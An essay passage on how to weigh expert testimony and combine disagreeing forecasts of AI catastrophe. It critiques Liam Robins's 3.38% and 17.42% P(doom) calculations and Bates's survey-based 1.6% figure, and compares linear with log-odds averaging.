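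Lewis thinks most people who accuse experts of bias have no good answer to the question "How are you better?" Showing that economists are politically biased doesn't help an amateur who is just as political and knows less economics. Even if only the experts are biased, they may know enough to remain the better guide. If one group really is too biased to trust, another may take its place. A sceptic who dismisses the safety researchers still has to account for the wider survey of AI researchers, whose median was 5%, and a pessimist who dismisses that survey still has to account for the superforecasters. Lewis is especially suspicious of anyone whose list of biased people includes everybody who disagrees with them.

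### What a biased witness is worth

The effect of bias on testimony can be calculated. Suppose 80% of experts would raise the alarm if the risk were real and 20% would if it weren't. An expert's alarm then favours the risk being real by 4 to 1. If only people who were already worried became experts, those figures might be 90% and 70%, and an alarm would favour the risk being real by only 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to 1.

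| What one expert does | Ordinary experts | Experts who were worried to begin with |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the alarm | Favours the risk by 4 to 1 | Favours the risk by 1.3 to 1 |
| Doesn't raise it | Favours no risk by 4 to 1 | Favours no risk by 3 to 1 |

Someone who starts at 10% should go to about 31% on hearing an ordinary expert's alarm, and to 12.5% on hearing a preselected one. The bias makes the testimony much weaker evidence, but the probability still rises. It would fall only if these experts raised the alarm more often when there was no risk than when there was, and hardly anyone has motives that would lead them to do that. Lewis makes a similar point about drug companies, which want favourable trials whether or not a drug works. Favourable trials are easier to get when the drug works, so even these companies' results are some evidence.

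The second row shows that people who speak against their bias are worth listening to. If an expert who entered the field worried says the danger is exaggerated, that is 3 to 1 evidence for safety. The same holds for sceptics with reputations to keep. If 90% of them would say "no danger" when there is none and 70% would still say so when there is, their reassurance is only 1.3 to 1 evidence for safety. A sceptic publicly changing sides would be 3 to 1 evidence for danger.

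This also means that a majority of experts can raise the alarm without making the risk more likely. Suppose seven out of ten experts raise the alarm, each deciding independently. If they are ordinary experts, the result favours the risk by 256 to 1. If they were all worried to begin with, it favours no risk by about 4.6 to 1, because the three who weren't alarmed are stronger evidence than the seven who were. Real experts influence one another, so both ratios are too large, and nobody knows the true percentages. But a critic who says that a survey is biased should be ready to say what it would have found without the bias, and whether the actual result was higher or lower.

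None of these figures is about the arguments. The pilot's colleague on the ground can redo her calculation, so he doesn't need to know how much oxygen she had. Likewise, someone who can follow the case for or against doom can check it without asking who pays its author. If they check carefully and find no mistake, they have good reason to set the author's motives aside. The motives still matter where the argument depends on something the reader has to take on trust, such as what a company saw in its private tests.

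A subtler bias, which Sempere thinks is strong, survives even careful checking. People who find the case for AI risk persuasive often work on it for years, while people who think it is nonsense do something else. So the case for AI risk has full-time advocates with an answer to every common objection, and nobody has put the same effort into the case against it. Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where a newcomer with one good objection meets someone who has heard it a hundred times. People worried about AI risk sometimes say that every newcomer disagrees for a different reason and that they can answer each one. That may be because the objections are all weak, or only because each objector was arguing alone.

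Suppose there are ten equally good arguments on each side, but the advocates have found nine of theirs and the critics only three. If each argument favours its side by 2 to 1 and they are all independent, a newcomer who judges every argument perfectly will think the evidence favours doom by 64 to 1. All twenty arguments together would leave the odds unchanged, so the newcomer is misled even though nobody has reasoned badly.

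Such selection makes winning most of the arguments weaker evidence than it feels, but it isn't a sign that a view is false. The same forecasters pointed out that there are also large collections of ready-made answers to creationists, and evolution is true. Selection affects scepticism too, since most people hear only from sceptics confident enough to write about it, and people with mild doubts in either direction rarely publish them.

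The best remedy is to get more people to look for the missing arguments, and to have people with no stake read the existing ones. Lewis passes on the philosopher Pablo Stafforini's suggestion for finding such readers. Someone with an unorthodox view and someone who doubts it agree on an expert who hasn't yet studied it, and the expert reads the full case for a fee. The doubter pays if the expert moves substantially towards the view, and otherwise its defender pays.

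## Combining an estimate with those of people who disagree

People who learn that good judges disagree with them have some reason to change their estimate, but there is no accepted rule for how far. The choice of rule can matter more than anything they believe about AI. Liam Robins, who blogs about AI and other subjects, published such a calculation in June 2025 and again in August 2026. His answer rose fivefold, although his view of AI had changed fairly little.

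### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, began with the "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims compiled by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Anyone who doesn't expect doom has to accept at least one of the claims, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that a hostile superintelligence would spare us. Robins assigned each claim a probability and combined these into a 30.63% chance of doom. Later that month, he revised the post and halved the probability that AI wouldn't try to take over, from 50% to 25%, which raised his estimate of doom to 37.5%.

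This seemed far too high to him, so he reduced it by three "Bayes factors". A Bayes factor is how many times more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

| Outside consideration | Factor in 2025 | What he did with it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of doom failed | 0.75 | Dropped it |
| Superforecasters think we'll probably be fine | 0.2 | Kept it, as a 60% weight |
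| AI developers and top officials seem to think so too | 0.6 | Dropped it |

The three factors multiply to 0.09, and 0.09 × 37.5% is 3.38%.

That calculation is wrong because a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. Multiplying odds of 0.6 (a probability of 37.5%) by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. A commenter pointed out that because Robins multiplied the probability instead, no argument could take him above 9%. The commenter also guessed that Robins might have chosen different factors if his own reasoning had led him to a different estimate. Robins had admitted that, before he started, he expected an answer between 1% and 5%.

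Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent evidence. But superforecasters know that earlier prophecies failed and that AI companies are pressing ahead, so their low estimates presumably already reflect both facts, which Robins then counted again.

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called his earlier method completely wrong. His own reasoning now gave 42.22%, mainly because he had become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 and less hopeful that greater intelligence makes an AI morally better. The old factors would have reduced 42.22% to 3.8%. Under the earlier method, his new opinions about AI would therefore have changed his final answer by less than half a percentage point, so nearly all of the rise to 17.42% came from the change of method.

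He gave two reasons for dropping the failed predictions. The first, that warnings about AI belong with leading experts' warnings about their own fields instead, is a good reason to give the failures little weight. Thomas's example of Jack and Jill undermines the second, that nobody could have observed a past extinction. The decision matters little, because the factor of 0.75, applied correctly to the odds, would have lowered 42.22% to 35%.

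Robins had argued that if the heads of AI companies thought AI would kill their children, they would stop. A government official replied in the comments that Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know and should ignore them. By 2026, Robins thought that developers might see the danger and carry on anyway, for the benefits or because none of them could stop alone, and that officials might be afraid to speak. Insiders were also speaking out more. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI development because of the risk of losing control.

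Dropping the consideration was reasonable, but Robins didn't apply his 2025 reasoning consistently. If insiders' silence is evidence of safety, their alarm has to be evidence of danger. Suppose they had a 90% chance of staying silent if AI was safe. A factor of 0.6 means they had a 54% chance of staying silent if it was dangerous, so alarm would be 4.6 times as likely if it was dangerous (46% against 10%). That would raise Robins's estimate from 42% to 77%. Few people would change their estimate that much because of a statement by company employees, which suggests that the factor of 0.6 gave too much weight to their silence.

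He kept the superforecasters but changed the figure. In 2025 he had cited 0.12%, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of 22 people. As a commenter noted, the organisers had recruited that group for its scepticism, so its median couldn't show what superforecasters in general believe. The new figure, 0.88%, was the median superforecaster's chance, in the institute's 2026 survey, that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave it a weight of 60%. He trusted superforecasters' ability to predict more than his own, but they had earned their reputation on short-term questions and had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. His final answer was

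0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He conceded that the 60% was largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

On that scale, the same weights give a much lower answer. The base-10 log-odds of 0.88% and 42.22% are −2.05 and −0.14, and their weighted average is −1.29, which converts to a probability of 4.9%. Robins would have had to give the superforecasters a weight of 90% to get that result by averaging probabilities.

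A linear average, meaning an average of the probabilities themselves, hardly registers how small a small number is. Suppose the superforecasters had been even less worried:

| Superforecasters' estimate | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.088% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| One in a million | 16.9% | 0.02% |

With a 40% weight on 42.22%, the linear average can't fall below 16.9%, however low the superforecasters' estimate is. If two different estimates are both below 50% or both above it, their log-odds average is further from 50% than their linear average.

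Linear averaging is right when one of the sources has the correct probability and you don't know which. Robins's formula is then the same as the one for model error, with a 60% chance that his reasoning is wrong and a fallback probability of 0.88%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on Less Wrong, defends linear averaging on these grounds and shows that log-odds averages may not add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the arrival of AGI into before 2035, 2035 to 2060, and later or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The log-odds average for every period is 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. If you scale the averages up to total 100%, the chance of AGI before 2035 depends on whether the forecasters gave separate probabilities for the other two periods.

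Averaging log-odds makes more sense when the sources have seen different amounts of the same evidence. One commenter on the post simulated forecasters who watch a single process and each stop at a random moment. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a rule that gives more weight to extreme probabilities does better. Commenters also cited results from the forecasting site Metaculus, where log-odds averages had beaten linear ones on yes-or-no questions.

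Neither average is right if the sources have independent evidence. In the post's example, a claim starts at 50%, and two experts each lower it to 25% for unrelated reasons. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, so together they have 9 to 1 against it, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If the claim had started at 10% and both had raised it to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%.

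For rare events, the reason the estimates differ matters a great deal. Say one experienced forager thinks there is a 30% chance that a mushroom is deadly, and another thinks the chance is one in a million. With equal weights, the log-odds average is about 0.07% and the linear average is 15%. Nobody should eat the mushroom, because the forager who sees a danger may have noticed something the other missed. A commenter on the Less Wrong post gave an opposite case. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The linear average is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet, but the tenth person doesn't understand lotteries.

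The disagreement about AI resembles the mushroom example more than the lottery example. Robins and the superforecasters mostly differ over what kind of thing a superintelligence would be, and if one picture is right the other is badly wrong, so linear averaging suits this case better. The Metaculus results are evidence for averaging log-odds, but they come from resolved questions, hardly any of which resemble human extinction. Linear averaging can, however, give too much influence to anyone with an alarming estimate. A person at 50% who receives a 10% weight keeps the average at 5% or more, so the weight has to be close to zero for people who don't understand the subject.

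Robins is also inconsistent. He took a linear average of his own estimate and the superforecasters' 0.88%, but that figure is a median, which ignores how worried the most worried superforecasters are. If linear averaging is right between the two sides, it should also be right within each side. The mean can be much higher than the median. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it was more than three times as high.

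### The essay that arrived at 1.6%

A similar dispute followed *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in which Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps that lead from the invention of AGI to an out-of-control AI causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall probability of 18.7%.

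Bates argued that this hides how unsure people are about each step. He had a computer pick one respondent's answer for each step at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat the process 5,000 times. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates averaged their log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), and got 1.6%.

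Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize in a contest for challenges to its views on AI (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). In the comments, two readers objected to the average. One said the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean, 9.7%.

They were right if the 5,000 results stand for possible worlds, as Bates describes them. Suppose a coin decides whether you draw from an urn in which 1 ball in 100 is black or one in which 60 are. Your chance of drawing a black ball is 30.5%, the ordinary average. The log-odds average is 11%, and anyone who offered bets on black at those odds would lose money on average. Bates's results show the same problem. If 5% of the possible worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average risk, more than 1.6%.

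Bates could answer that the results are opinions, and that averaging opinions in log-odds is defensible. He also cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread, because a low-risk world and a high-risk one call for different preparations. But Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who defends log-odds averages, thought the essay had a worse fault in treating the steps as independent. If one respondent gives every step 90% and another gives every step 20%, their own totals are 53% and 0.006%, which average 27%. Picking each step's answer at random from either of them gives totals that average 2.8%. This mixing combines worried answers on some steps with relaxed answers on others, while real people tend to be worried or relaxed throughout. Sevilla would have combined each person's total instead.

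Extreme answers are also a problem when averaging log-odds, because a single answer of 0% makes the average 0%, whatever the other answers are. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as surer than one who wrote 100%. Sevilla suggested ignoring people who say 0%, or limiting the most extreme answers. Both suggestions are sensible, but each is another choice that affects the result.

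### Counting the same opinion twice

Every rule for combining estimates goes wrong if people have already adjusted their estimates to one another's. This is why Lewis distinguishes a person's "credence by my lights", which is their own view, from their "credence all things considered", which also takes other people's views into account. He recommends acting on the second but usually publishing the first, so that others can combine it with their own without counting anyone's view twice.

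Take three invented forecasters. Ana's own reasoning gives a 30% chance of doom, and Ben's and Cleo's each give 3%:

| | By their own lights | If Ben and Cleo copy Ana | If they partly defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben | 3% | 30% | 16.5% |
| Cleo | 3% | 30% | 16.5% |
| Average | 12% | 30% | 21% |

In the last column, Ben hears Ana's number and averages it with his own. Cleo then hears Ana's number and Ben's new one, and averages all three. Each step is reasonable, yet Ana's original estimate now has two-thirds of the weight in the group's average, when it should have one-third. Someone who sees only the published numbers would think that the three roughly agree.

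The error is much larger if a reader treats the copied estimates as independent evidence. For a reader who starts at 5%, one forecaster's estimate of 30% is evidence of about 8 to 1 in favour of doom. Three independent estimates of 30% would raise the reader's probability to about 97%, but if Ben and Cleo only copied Ana, the reader should stop at 30%.

When people copy one another's estimates, counting each estimate separately can make the risk look too large if the group is worried, or too small if it is sceptical. Superforecasters know each other's views well, and so do people who work on AI safety, so a hundred estimates from either group provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

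Robins's figures show how hard it is to keep an inside view separate from an all-things-considered credence. He calls the 42.22% his inside view, but when he first considered whether researchers could align a superintelligence, he thought the effort was wishful thinking, then asked who he was to contradict Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. So the number probably included some deference before he openly deferred to anyone. The 17.42% is his all-things-considered figure, which already gives weight to other people's views. A reader who averages it with the superforecasters' 0.88% gets 9.1%, and has therefore given the superforecasters 80% of the weight against Robins's inside view, perhaps while believing it was half.

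### Reporting the result

Robins did publish both his numbers, the 60% weight and his reasons for it, which is why other people can check his work. He didn't show how much the answer depends on his choices:

| Weight on the superforecasters | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 23% |
| 40% | 26% | 11% |
| 60% | 17% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

Reporting a range from 2% to 34% is more honest than reporting 17.42%, because nobody has the precision that two decimal places suggest. Someone who wants a single number can still pick one from the table and say why.

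The estimates should also be about the same event. Robins's probabilities imply that about 9 of his 42 percentage points come from futures in which no AI tries to take over but people still don't get to enjoy peace. Many of those futures wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the superforecasters' survey. Without those 9 points, his figure is 33% and the linear average falls to 14%. The date matters too. Using the superforecasters' 2.4% estimate for 2100 instead of 0.88% raises the linear average only to 18% but the log-odds average to 8.7%.

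Sceptics can follow the same steps. Suppose a sceptic's own reasoning leads her to 0.1%, and she gives a 40% weight to the AI researchers' median of 5% because some of them know the systems better than she does. Her linear average is 2.1% and her log-odds average is 0.5%. A critic can fairly ask what weight she gave to everyone else if she publishes only the 0.1%, but if she publishes only the 2.1%, the next person to average it with the researchers' 5% will count the researchers twice.
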